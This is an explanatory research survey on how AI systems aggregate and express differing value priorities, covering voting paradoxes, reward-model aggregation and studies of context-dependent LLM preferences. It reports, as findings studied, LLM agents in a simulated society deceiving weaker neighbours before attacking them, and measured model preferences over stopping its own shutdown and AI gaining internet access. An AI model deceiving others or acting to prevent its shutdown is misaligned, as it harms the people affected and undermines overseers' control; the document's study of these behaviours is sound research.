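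The method requires a monitor that already knows which combinations are harmful and how harmful they are. It also assumes that all the robots have the same order of priorities, and that none will accept a worse result on its own task in order to keep the corridor clear. An earlier paper, *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), similarly divides blame for falling short of the best joint result. Agents with different value systems may disagree about which result is best, so they would first have to settle whose standard to use. Rustagi lists conflicts between agents operating under different contexts as future work.

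### Societies of language model agents

More recent simulations use language models as agents, and researchers assign their values by prompt instead of programming their preferences. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a community of 25 agents, all running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The agents worked in shared factories, needed resources every day to survive, and could send messages, give gifts or attack. The researchers emphasised or suppressed one of Schwartz's ten values at a time.

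In the main experiments, every agent received the same instruction. Suppressing benevolence soon caused the population to collapse. Without any instruction, the gap between the stable population and the level below which it tended to collapse was 19.0. Suppressing benevolence reduced the gap to 5.4, so a much smaller loss could start a collapse. Suppressing tradition raised the gap slightly, to 21.4.

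The researchers then varied the share of agents who received an instruction about values. The average population changed abruptly when about 25% of agents had benevolence suppressed, and when about 75% had power emphasised. A minority with different priorities can therefore change the outcome for everyone. However, the other agents received no such instruction and kept the model's usual tendencies, so the experiment did not bring together groups with opposing rankings.

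The agents also misled one another. In one case without benevolence, an agent chose a weaker neighbour and sent it reassuring messages before attacking. Across the runs, emphasising power correlated strongly with both betrayal and deception (0.87 for each). GPT-5 identified these behaviours from the agents' logs, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may share biases with the model it was evaluating. They also designed the community to have scarce resources, which makes cooperation unusually important. The exact tipping points they found depend on the model.

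Other studies find that results vary between models. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared altruistic, selfish and mixed societies, and found that the proportion of altruists affected larger and smaller models differently. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), agents repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a common pool. Changing how the prompt described their willingness to cooperate affected some models' behaviour, but the effect was not consistent across model families.

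These simulations can show the effects of different priorities only if the agents adopt the priorities in their prompts. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) tests whether agents modelled on World Values Survey respondents take on their assigned values at the start, and whether they keep them as they interact.

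## What happens when differing priorities are merged into one standard

A single standard applies one set of priorities to all people and situations. Developers sometimes choose such a standard deliberately, but they can also create one by accident if they pool people's choices without recording who made them or in what circumstances.

### Averaging one person's priorities

Ana gives efficiency and ecology weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on business trips, and 0.3 and 0.7 on leisure trips. If half her trips are for business, software that ignores their purpose might use the average, 0.55 and 0.45, for every trip. Route A then scores 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.585, and route B scores 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.580, so the software always picks route A. This is a mistake on leisure trips, because Ana's weights for those trips give route A 0.41 and route B 0.68.

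The choice is also sensitive to small changes in her mix of trips. If business trips fell from 50% to 48% of the total, the average efficiency weight would be 0.54, and the software would switch to route B for every trip, which would be wrong for all her business trips instead.

Averaging doesn't produce a compromise either. Route C, which scores 0.6 for efficiency and 0.5 for ecology, is 0.18 below the best route for Ana's business trips and 0.15 below the best for her leisure trips. Route A falls 0.27 short on leisure trips, and route B falls 0.28 short on business trips. If she had to use one route for everything and wanted to avoid large losses, she would choose C. But the average of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so it can't select C.

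### Majorities that contradict each other

Merging the priorities of several people can fail even when each person is consistent. Suppose three housemates vote on the priorities of a home robot:

| Housemate | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | safety | privacy | speed |
| Marco | privacy | speed | safety |
| Ines | speed | safety | privacy |

Two of the three housemates rank safety above privacy, two rank privacy above speed, and two rank speed above safety. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no value beats both others. If the housemates vote on two values at a time, the order of the votes decides the result. Speed wins if they first vote between safety and privacy, while safety wins if they first vote between privacy and speed.

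Other voting rules have problems too. The economist Kenneth Arrow published a famous theorem about them in 1951. In its usual modern form, it says that when at least two people rank at least three options, no rule for merging their rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete collective ranking without cycles.
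- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

There are enough housemates and values for the theorem to apply, but a designer can question some of its conditions. The first condition may be too strong, because people's rankings often have something in common. For example, if all three housemates agreed that safety was not the least important value, majority voting could not produce a cycle. The second may also be too strong, since a robot may need only a decision, not a full ranking. In the housemates' case, though, the cycle still leaves the robot without a clear top priority.

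The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If the housemates instead give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to their first, second and third values, the averages tie at one-third each. If Lena cares far more about safety and gives weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, safety's average rises to 0.43 and the other two fall to 0.28. Weights can settle a cycle, but only if 0.8 from Lena means the same as 0.8 from Marco. They also give Lena a reason to exaggerate how much she cares about safety.

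### Finding the consensus closest to everyone

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, treat merging as a search for the value system with the smallest total distance from everyone's own. They first merge people's judgements of how well each action serves each value, then their preferences between values. A preference is a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. For one pair of values, the method finds the consensus *P* that minimises

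(Σ *w*ᵢ |*P*ᵢ − *P*|ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ

where *P*ᵢ is member *i*'s preference and *w*ᵢ is that member's influence. The method is called ℓp-regression after the exponent *p*, which determines how much large disagreements count. Suppose three members with equal influence have preferences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9:

- With *p* = 1, the consensus is the median, 0.3. The member at 0.9 could move to 1 without changing it.
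- With *p* = 2, it is the mean, about 0.47.
- As *p* approaches infinity, only the largest disagreement matters, and the consensus is the midpoint between the two extremes, 0.55.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first result utilitarian because it reflects the majority, and the last egalitarian because it protects the member furthest from the consensus. But the egalitarian version minimises the largest gap on any single number, so a member with moderate gaps on many numbers could still be worse off overall. The largest single loss in *Elessar* has the same limitation.

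### Thirty-four countries and two values

Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrated the method with survey data from 34 countries in the European Values Study. They compared religiosity with permissiveness, and measured each country's preference for religiosity by the share of people who called religion important. The table shows the consensus preference for religiosity, where a number above 0.5 means religiosity ranks above permissiveness. The middle row uses the *p* at which the result is equally far from the two extremes.

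| Exponent | Equal influence for each country | Influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| intermediate *p* | 0.543 | 0.512 |
| *p* = infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

At *p* = 1, the order of the two values depended on whether countries were weighted equally or by population. The same choice changed the consensus on adoption by same-sex couples, which was negative with equal weights and positive with population weights. The consensus on divorce was positive in every version.

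Seventeen countries had a preference of 0.48 or less and seventeen had 0.51 or more, so any consensus between 0.48 and 0.51 minimises the total distance as well as 0.504 does. A consensus of 0.49, for example, would have put permissiveness first.

The egalitarian figure of 0.580 is the midpoint between Czechia, at 0.22, and Georgia, at 0.94. The other 32 countries could have any preferences between those two without affecting it, and population has no influence. This makes the rule easy to manipulate. If Georgia had reported 1 instead of 0.94, the egalitarian consensus would have risen to 0.61, while the consensus at *p* = 1 would have stayed the same.

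These numbers already combined the answers of people within each country. Russia's 0.51 means about half of the respondents there considered religion important, not that a typical Russian was almost indifferent between the two values. Lera-Leri and colleagues say the case study is meant to show how the method works, not to give realistic insights about European values.

The study also used only two values, so it couldn't reveal a problem that appears with three. The method calculates the consensus for each pair of values separately, so the results can form a cycle. For the three housemates' rankings, *p* = 1 reproduces the contradictory majorities, and *p* = 2 gives each preference in the cycle a strength of two-thirds. The egalitarian version gives 0.5 for every pair, which avoids the contradiction but leaves the robot with no priorities.

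Merging judgements can also give a value a meaning that nobody holds. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, imagine two people who both put security first. One thinks security requires widespread gun ownership, and the other strict gun control. The consensus still puts security first, but its merged view of guns may match neither person's. Abia and colleagues suggest defining public and private security as separate values, or leaving a value out of the consensus when its meanings differ too much. They also propose judging a merged value system by how closely its decisions match decisions based on each member's own value system.

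### When one consensus becomes several

The group's 2024 journal article, *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, added a second case study, an online consultation in which citizens evaluate government policies. The article still looked for a single consensus. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the number of agreements depend on how much people are willing to concede.

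In this method, each agent sets a limit on how different another agent's value system may be. Agents within each other's limits form a link. Each agent then repeatedly moves a little towards the agents it is linked to and a little back towards its own original position. Links break when the gap between two agents exceeds either one's limit, and new links can form. The process ends with one or more groups, each with a shared value system.

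Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied this to 876 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation. With the loosest limits, everyone joined one group, and the average distance between two members' original weights was 0.25. Tighter limits produced three groups with an average distance of 0.12, then eight groups with 0.08. A single consensus would have hidden that one of the eight groups most favoured making the municipality a supplier of sustainable energy for the whole country, while another ranked that option last.

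The tightest limits produced 45 groups, many with only one member. Smaller groups naturally contain more similar people, so the falling distances do not by themselves show that eight agreements are better than one. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also report that participants were generally better off than under ℓp-regression, but they measured this with the same utility function that their method maximises. The limits also apply to the current gap between two agents, not to how far each has moved, so a series of small concessions could take someone further from her original position than she meant to allow.

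### How a reward model merges people silently

Developers of language models often merge priorities without stating a rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score the preferred responses higher. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. They usually fit the reward model to the pooled comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats disagreement as random noise around one shared opinion.

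Hidden context is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who is answering or why they are asking. Suppose a travel assistant can suggest a fast, a balanced or a green route. It learns from comparisons by people on two kinds of trip, but the data don't record which kind.

| Trip | Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
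| Business | 60% | fast | balanced | green |
| Leisure | 40% | balanced | green | fast |

The fast route beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. Yet with enough data, the reward model gives the balanced route the highest score. This is because it ranks options by their Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An option's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative:

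- Fast: the average of 60% and 60%, or 0.60.
- Balanced: the average of 40% against fast and 100% against green, or 0.70.
- Green: the average of 40% against fast and 0% against balanced, or 0.20.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this result back through several fields. They credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) with stating it for human feedback in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove it by showing that, at the best fit, the model's average predicted chance of an option winning must equal the option's actual average win rate, so an option that wins more often must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any score to any response.

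The balanced route may be a sensible compromise, since it is nobody's last choice. But no one decided that the assistant should compromise, and business travellers would get their first choice if it knew the purpose of their trips. The pooled comparisons would also look the same if the two rows described two kinds of people instead of two kinds of trip, so no one could tell from them alone whether the assistant needed to know more about its users or about their situations.

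### Technical choices that change the winner

The Borda score of an option depends on which other options are in the data, which violates Arrow's fourth condition. If nobody had compared the green route with anything, the fast route would have beaten the balanced one by 60% to 40% and received the higher reward, even though people's preferences between those two routes would not have changed.

Repeated answers can have a similar effect. Suppose the dataset contains four differently worded suggestions for the fast route, and people have no preference among them. Each version of the fast route now has a Borda score of 0.54 and the balanced route has 0.52, so the paraphrases have changed the winner. This matters for language models because they can easily produce many versions of the same answer. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses with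 close neighbours, but someone still has to define which responses count as close.

Preparing the data can matter as much as choosing the algorithm. According to the survey, many prominent alignment projects replace a split vote on two responses with the majority's answer before training. The fast route then wins both of its comparisons outright and gets the highest reward. This changes the recommendation for every traveller, even though a team might think of the step as removing noise.

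The reward model's structure can even lead it to contradict a preference that all annotators share. In practice, a reward model uses the same parameters to score every response, so improving its fit to some comparisons can worsen its fit to others. The survey reports a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers. Later work extended the result to more complex models. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

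### How much people care

Pooled comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 people would each gain 1 unit of welfare from the fast route compared with the balanced one, while the other 40 would each lose 5. The balanced route is then better by 140 units in total. If the 40 would lose only 0.1 each, the fast route is better by 56. But if each person names only the option that is better for them, both cases produce the same 60–40 split in favor of the fast route.

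According to the survey, a standard reward model's top response may, in the worst case, provide only a small fraction of the best possible average welfare. This fraction shrinks as people's answers become more consistent, because a slight preference then looks the same as a strong one. Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible guarantee for this kind of data, though its worst-case loss also grows as answers become more consistent. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in an average comparison, rather than scoring each response. In the travel assistant example, it would always choose the fast route. For the housemates' cycle, it would give each value priority a third of the time, which reflects their disagreement but would make the robot unpredictable.

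Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one could help. Under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population, while one is not, because pooling single answers from different people loses information about which preferences go together.

Training can then amplify a small majority. Suppose people prefer one response to another by 60% to 40%, and the language model originally produced both equally often. The difference in reward is the logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. In the standard formula, training multiplies the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by exp(β × 0.41), where β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. With β = 10, the ratio becomes about 58 to 1, so the model gives the majority's response about 98% of the time. This value of β is realistic because it corresponds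 to a common default in direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

When differing priorities are merged into one standard, average results can hide who loses. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two datasets of human comparisons, then measured how strongly it favoured the responses chosen by people with different levels of education. The fit tended to be worse for education groups that had contributed fewer comparisons. The overall average barely reflected this because it counted every comparison equally, and those groups had few.

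### A set of rewards that disagrees as people do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the single reward function with a weighted set of them. A set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that prefer one response equals the share of people who do. The paper measures error as the average squared difference between the two shares.

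In the travel example, two reward functions are enough to reproduce every split exactly. One ranks the routes as business travellers do and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them as leisure travellers do and has a weight of 0.4. A single reward function that matches the majority preference on every pair is off by 0.4 on two of the three pairs, which gives an average squared error of about 0.107.

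The method doesn't require a record of who gave which answer, but it does require several people's answers to each comparison. It trains one reward model on the observed splits, then trains each new model on the remaining error, and adjusts all the weights after each addition. This is an approximation, because finding a perfectly calibrated set can be computationally intractable even for a single prompt. A small set can come close, and the number of reward functions needed for a given error does not grow with the number of people. Halpern and colleagues also prove that removing the most extreme reward functions from a set causes only a limited loss of calibration.

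They tested the method on four datasets, three with human judgements and one with model-generated judgements. On new prompts, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single reward function could achieve, even one that always agreed with the majority. Using more than about six models brought little further benefit. However, this benchmark counts each reward function as a vote for one response. It leaves out the probability that a standard reward model also implies for each comparison, which can match a 60–40 split.

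Matching the splits doesn't reveal everything about a population. Suppose half of all travellers rank the routes fast, balanced, green, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison splits 50–50, and nobody puts the balanced route first. If instead half rank them balanced, fast, green and the other half rank them in reverse, every comparison still splits 50–50, but half the travellers put the balanced route first. A calibrated set could represent either population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that overcoming it would require richer questions, such as asking for the best of several responses.

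Preserving disagreement also doesn't determine which reward function the assistant should use for a particular trip. If it picks one at random according to the weights, a business traveller gets her first choice 60% of the time and a leisure traveller gets his 40% of the time. Overall, travellers get their first choice on 52% of trips, fewer than the 60% if the assistant always suggested the fast route. Random selection makes more sense for writing stories, where variety is useful in itself. To serve each traveller well, the assistant needs to find out the purpose of the trip or let the traveller choose.

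### When a single standard makes sense

Some decisions affect everyone and can't vary from person to person. A municipality can't both build a large solar park and leave the same fields empty, and three housemates who share a robot need a rule for when it enters an occupied room. In such cases, a merged standard can be better than the alternatives, such as letting the loudest participant decide.

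Merging can also give some influence to people who don't take part. Abia and colleagues note that 137,622 people took part in Paris's participatory budget in 2023, about 6.5% of the city's population, and that participants in such schemes may be wealthier than average. A value system that represents the whole city could partly correct for this. They cite earlier work in which combining participants' votes with such a value system largely satisfied both participants and non-participants.

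Pooling works well when people mostly agree and their differences are mistakes. If ten annotators check whether a summary is accurate and one misreads it, averaging their answers is better than building a separate reward function for that annotator. But it can be hard to tell mistakes from differences in priorities.

Anyone can inspect a stated rule such as ℓp-regression, repeat the calculation, and object to the exponent or to how much influence each member has. Discussion can reveal arguments that a formula would miss, but its outcome may depend on who is present and who dominates. A formula gives the same result for the same inputs, but it can leave members with a result they would never have agreed to.

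The people who choose the rule still have a great deal of power. Abia and colleagues suggest a high *p* when a minority needs protection, for example to fund ramps for people who can't use stairs, and *p* = 1 to limit the influence of a small group trying to undermine the process. Both aims may be reasonable, but an organiser who already knows where each group stands can choose *p* to get the result she wants. Setting *p* before collecting people's priorities would make this harder.

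Developers of reward models could make their rules similarly open to challenge by reporting whose comparisons they used, how often people disagreed, and whether they replaced split votes with the majority's answer. A leisure traveller using the travel assistant could tell from that last detail alone whether to expect her first choice or her last.

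## How language models' value priorities change with context

Researchers disagree about whether a language model applies the same priorities everywhere, as developers might expect if they trained it on a single reward that merges many people's judgements. Some have found that a model's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes, and they treat that ranking as a property of the model. Others have found that the ranking changes when the same question comes up in a different task. Both groups say a model "prefers" an outcome if it usually chooses it, whether or not the model wants anything.

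### The case for stable utilities

Much of the dispute goes back to *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. For each pair, the model was asked which outcome it would prefer and could answer only "A" or "B". From these choices the researchers estimated each outcome's utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it.

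They treated each utility as slightly uncertain, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.5), or about 69%. A set of utilities can predict a model's choices well only if those choices are consistent with one another, and the predictions improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the housemates' votes.

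Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, meaning how much of one thing has the same utility as a given amount of another. They fitted a utility curve for each thing, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the quantity. By this calculation, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly. The logarithm makes these rates sensitive to small differences in utility. If *a* is 0.5 for both countries and one Japanese life has a utility 1.15 higher than one American life, the rate is exp(1.15 / 0.5), or about 10 to 1. If the gap shrinks to 0.8, the rate falls to about 5 to 1.

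To check that the utilities were stable, the researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different wording, with different option labels, and after long records of unrelated software work. The utilities stayed highly correlated. But the surrounding text was never relevant to the choice in these tests, so the models might still choose differently when the same question comes up as part of a task.

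Later work supports the finding that models' choices are coherent. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the chosen one. More capable models contradicted themselves less. The models also ranked ten question types similarly, with a typical correlation of about 0.79 between two models. They favoured questions that asked them to explain a concept, and avoided ethical judgements and questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. However, the study compared different kinds of task and did not test whether the same choice changes when it is placed inside different tasks. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports few cycles in models' economic choices, but leaves open whether those preferences persist in other economic environments.

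### The same questions in five tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, released in June 2026, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested whether models' value priorities change with the deployment context, which they define as the high-level task a model is performing when it makes a choice. The five contexts were a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a script for a vlog (a video diary), and a neutral prompt with only the question. One line before the question set the task, and another after the options told the model to reason within it. The model could then write a few hundred words of reasoning before choosing A or B. The researchers repeated both experiments with immediate one-token answers and found the same general patterns.

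They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected over 1.2 million decisions.

The first experiment compared 15 countries in pairs on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes, and two were factual: which is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. For each trait and each pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the model chose differently. Across the five models, 37% of 300 such comparisons showed a significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, they also measured how much difference other changes to the prompt or settings made:

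| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| The task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The wording of the question | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature, which controls how random the model's output is | 8 of 150 (5%) |

Temperature therefore had no more effect than chance would. Rewording had little, though 30 comparisons is a small sample.

Every model also shifted in the same direction, ranking countries in the Global South higher than its own average in the vlog and countries in the Global North higher than its average under the neutral prompt. In an earlier audit, Kerche and colleagues used neutral questions and concluded that GPT-4o-mini systematically favours the Global North. The new results suggest that neutral questions elicit some of the highest rankings that models give to the Global North.

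In the second experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes from six domains, and the researchers fitted separate utilities for each context. The rankings of all 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

| Domain | Example | Average change in rank | Comparisons with a significant change |
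|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | saving 100 dogs | 3.1 | 34% |
| Human life | preventing one death in a given region | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model itself | stopping its own shutdown | 2.7 | 22% |
| Money | receiving or owing $10,000 | 2.1 | 20% |
| AI agency | an AI gains internet access | 2.7 | 19% |
| World events | nuclear war | 1.4 | 7% |

Exchange rates between outcomes also changed with context. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts.

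### Why both sides can cite these results

Many outcomes can change places between two rankings that have a correlation of 0.96. If half of the 50 outcomes moved two places and the other half moved three, the correlation would still be about 0.98. The list includes nuclear war, large debts and saved lives, which stay far apart in any context and keep the correlation high. The 0.96 supports the claim that models consistently put saving a life above receiving money. But the claim that GPT-4o values a Japanese life as much as ten American ones depends on small differences within one domain, where Trhlik and colleagues found much of the instability.

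The figures against stability may also overstate how much priorities change. The 60.8% includes any outcome that moved in at least one of ten pairs of contexts, but only 21.9% of individual comparisons were significant. Fourteen of the 50 outcomes involve preventing a death or adding a year of life in one of seven regions. A model that valued all lives equally would assign the seven regions nearly equal utilities, so a tiny shift could reorder them.

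The 2.47 figure comes from dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" fixed at zero, which differs somewhat from what Mazeika and colleagues measured. Such a ratio is unstable when the second utility is small. If the first utility is 2, a small drop in the second from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the ratio from 10 to 20. This probably explains the most extreme results, in which the highest rate was dozens of times the lowest. Noise alone would also make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest. Averaging over pairs of contexts instead of taking the extremes gave a median factor of 1.55. The figures are good evidence that exchange rates aren't fixed, but they don't show how far any particular rate will move.

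The two sets of findings are compatible if a model's choices are coherent within each task but differ between tasks. Such a model would have a contextual value system. Greater capability might increase both coherence and context-dependence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most context-sensitive of the five models and the small Llama was the least, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

### Changed priorities or a guess about the user

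Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expects. A vlog script has to be in the user's voice, and a Reddit post should sound as if it belongs on Reddit. A human ghostwriter might therefore name a different "cooler country" in each without changing her opinion of any of them.

The researchers say that their conclusion holds whatever the cause. That is right for readers of the finished article, because its content depends on the context either way. The cause matters more for predicting what a model will do when it acts on its own. One could investigate the cause by telling the model in every context exactly what the user wants. If the differences disappeared, they probably came from the model's guesses about what the user wanted.

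An exploratory test suggests that the effect on ordinary writing may be small, at least for tone. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts in the five contexts, and the researchers scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The models' ranking on each trait changed with context, but the median difference in scores was 0.3 percentage points.

### From a questionnaire to a concrete conflict

Researchers can also vary the context by comparing what a model endorses in general with what it recommends when values conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model first answered a 40-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten values. It then responded to stories in which values from opposite sides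 of Schwartz's circle conflicted, such as one about a country that wants to build a dam for its own power that would harm ecosystems downstream. GPT-4o wrote the stories from templates and scored how strongly each response expressed each value, from 1 to 6. Its scores agreed with human raters' scores about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

The table shows the values whose relative importance changed most consistently between the questionnaire and the conflicts.

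| Value | Average change | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues describe this as a move from ideals to pragmatism. The label fits universalism and benevolence, since concern for everyone gave way to concern for people nearby. It fits tradition and conformity less well. These two values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, and the stories set both against the same three values, yet their priorities moved in opposite directions. Each pair of values had only three story templates, so details of the stories may have caused the difference.

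In another condition, the models were told that delay would cause systemic failure and that they had to choose immediately. Security became more important in all ten models, and hedonism became less important. Some of this shift may reflect the changed facts, because an imminent failure gives a model good reason to care about security even if its priorities are constant.

Models also adopted priorities on request. They expressed a value more strongly than under a neutral prompt when assigned the side of a conflict that favored it, and less strongly when assigned the other side. This held for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to treat hedonism as its supreme principle, hedonism rose from last place to first. This shows that models follow instructions, but it is little evidence of what they prioritize without them.

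This flexibility had limits. When the researchers invited criticism of a value, all ten models turned against stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition, but none turned against self-direction or universalism on balance. Heath similarly found that people's judgements shifted less with the situation when they held a value firmly.

### What a forced choice leaves out

A model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't indicate that its answer depends on the situation. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this restriction matters, using 24 models and 16 values. They compared each model's ranking of the values in the abstract with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In some conditions, the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

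Models gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. When the researchers left the neutral answers out of the rankings, the rankings matched forced choices in the dilemmas more closely. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few decisive choices remained. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly found that models' apparent consistency depended strongly on how researchers asked about their values.

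A model that answers "depends" may be evading the question or accurately describing its own behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues' method records a preference either way, so the resulting utilities can predict forced choices very well and still make the model's priorities look more settled than they are.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own abstract ranking into its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation. This rarely brought the model's choices in the dilemmas closer to the ranking, and often moved them further from it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues could move any single value to the top, so it seems much easier to make a model follow one value than to make it keep 16 in order. Developers probably can't get a stable ranking just by putting it in the system prompt.

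Coherent choices may also have little effect on what a model does outside the test. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and predicted 94% of new choices correctly. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won a competition. If the utilities motivated the models, their work should have been better when they ranked the outcome highly, but a panel of other models preferred that work only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%, so they were able to do better. Writing quality is only one kind of behaviour, but a model whose forced choices favour one nationality does not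 necessarily work harder for it.

### Training, prompt and reasoning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, offer a general account of why a model's answers vary. They write the value a model expresses as

**v** = *C*(*P*, *E*)

*P*, the prior, is what training has stored in the model's parameters. *E*, the environment, is the prompt. *C*, cognition, is the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which combines *P* and *E*. The researchers queried each of 106 models 150,000 times, using survey questions set in 625 scenarios, and compared the results with answers from about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey.

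Each of the three factors made a difference:

- **Training.** Later models in the same family gave more tightly clustered answers. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, shifted the average answer in a direction that depended on the model family.
- **Prompt.** Scenarios about economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy moved power, stimulation and hedonism most, and hardly affected universalism and benevolence.
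- **Reasoning.** Written reasoning made models 10% to 14% less sensitive to economic, normative and hierarchical pressure, but 13% more sensitive to risk.

With reasoning included, the framework explained about 60% of the variation in answers on average. The stability of universalism is hard to reconcile with the study of conflicts, where it lost importance in eight of ten models. One possible reason is that survey questions rarely require a model to choose between universalism and anything else, so the value can look stable.

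Zhang, Chen and colleagues also argue that models have a stable core of values, because each model's answers vary around a centre of its own. But any set of answers has an average, and the researchers define a model's values as a stable structure from the start. Some of their evidence for stability comes from a task in which models chose an emoji for a tweet. The models often repeated the same wrong answer, which shows a consistent bias but not necessarily a value. Answers also varied more in some models than in others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the spread of any other model in the main table, which fits Claude Sonnet 4.6's sensitivity to context in the June study.

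### Values in real conversations

All these experiments use questions written by researchers. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) instead studied what people asked Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than facts. The same model labelled the values that each response expressed or implied. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels they checked.

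The researchers found 3,307 distinct values. A few, such as helpfulness (23.4%), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), appeared in many kinds of conversation. Most were rare and tied to particular subjects. "Healthy boundaries" was disproportionately common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in questions about the ethics of technology. The values Claude expressed also varied with the user's. When users expressed "authenticity", Claude often did too, but it responded to "deception" with "honesty". It strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, usually when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

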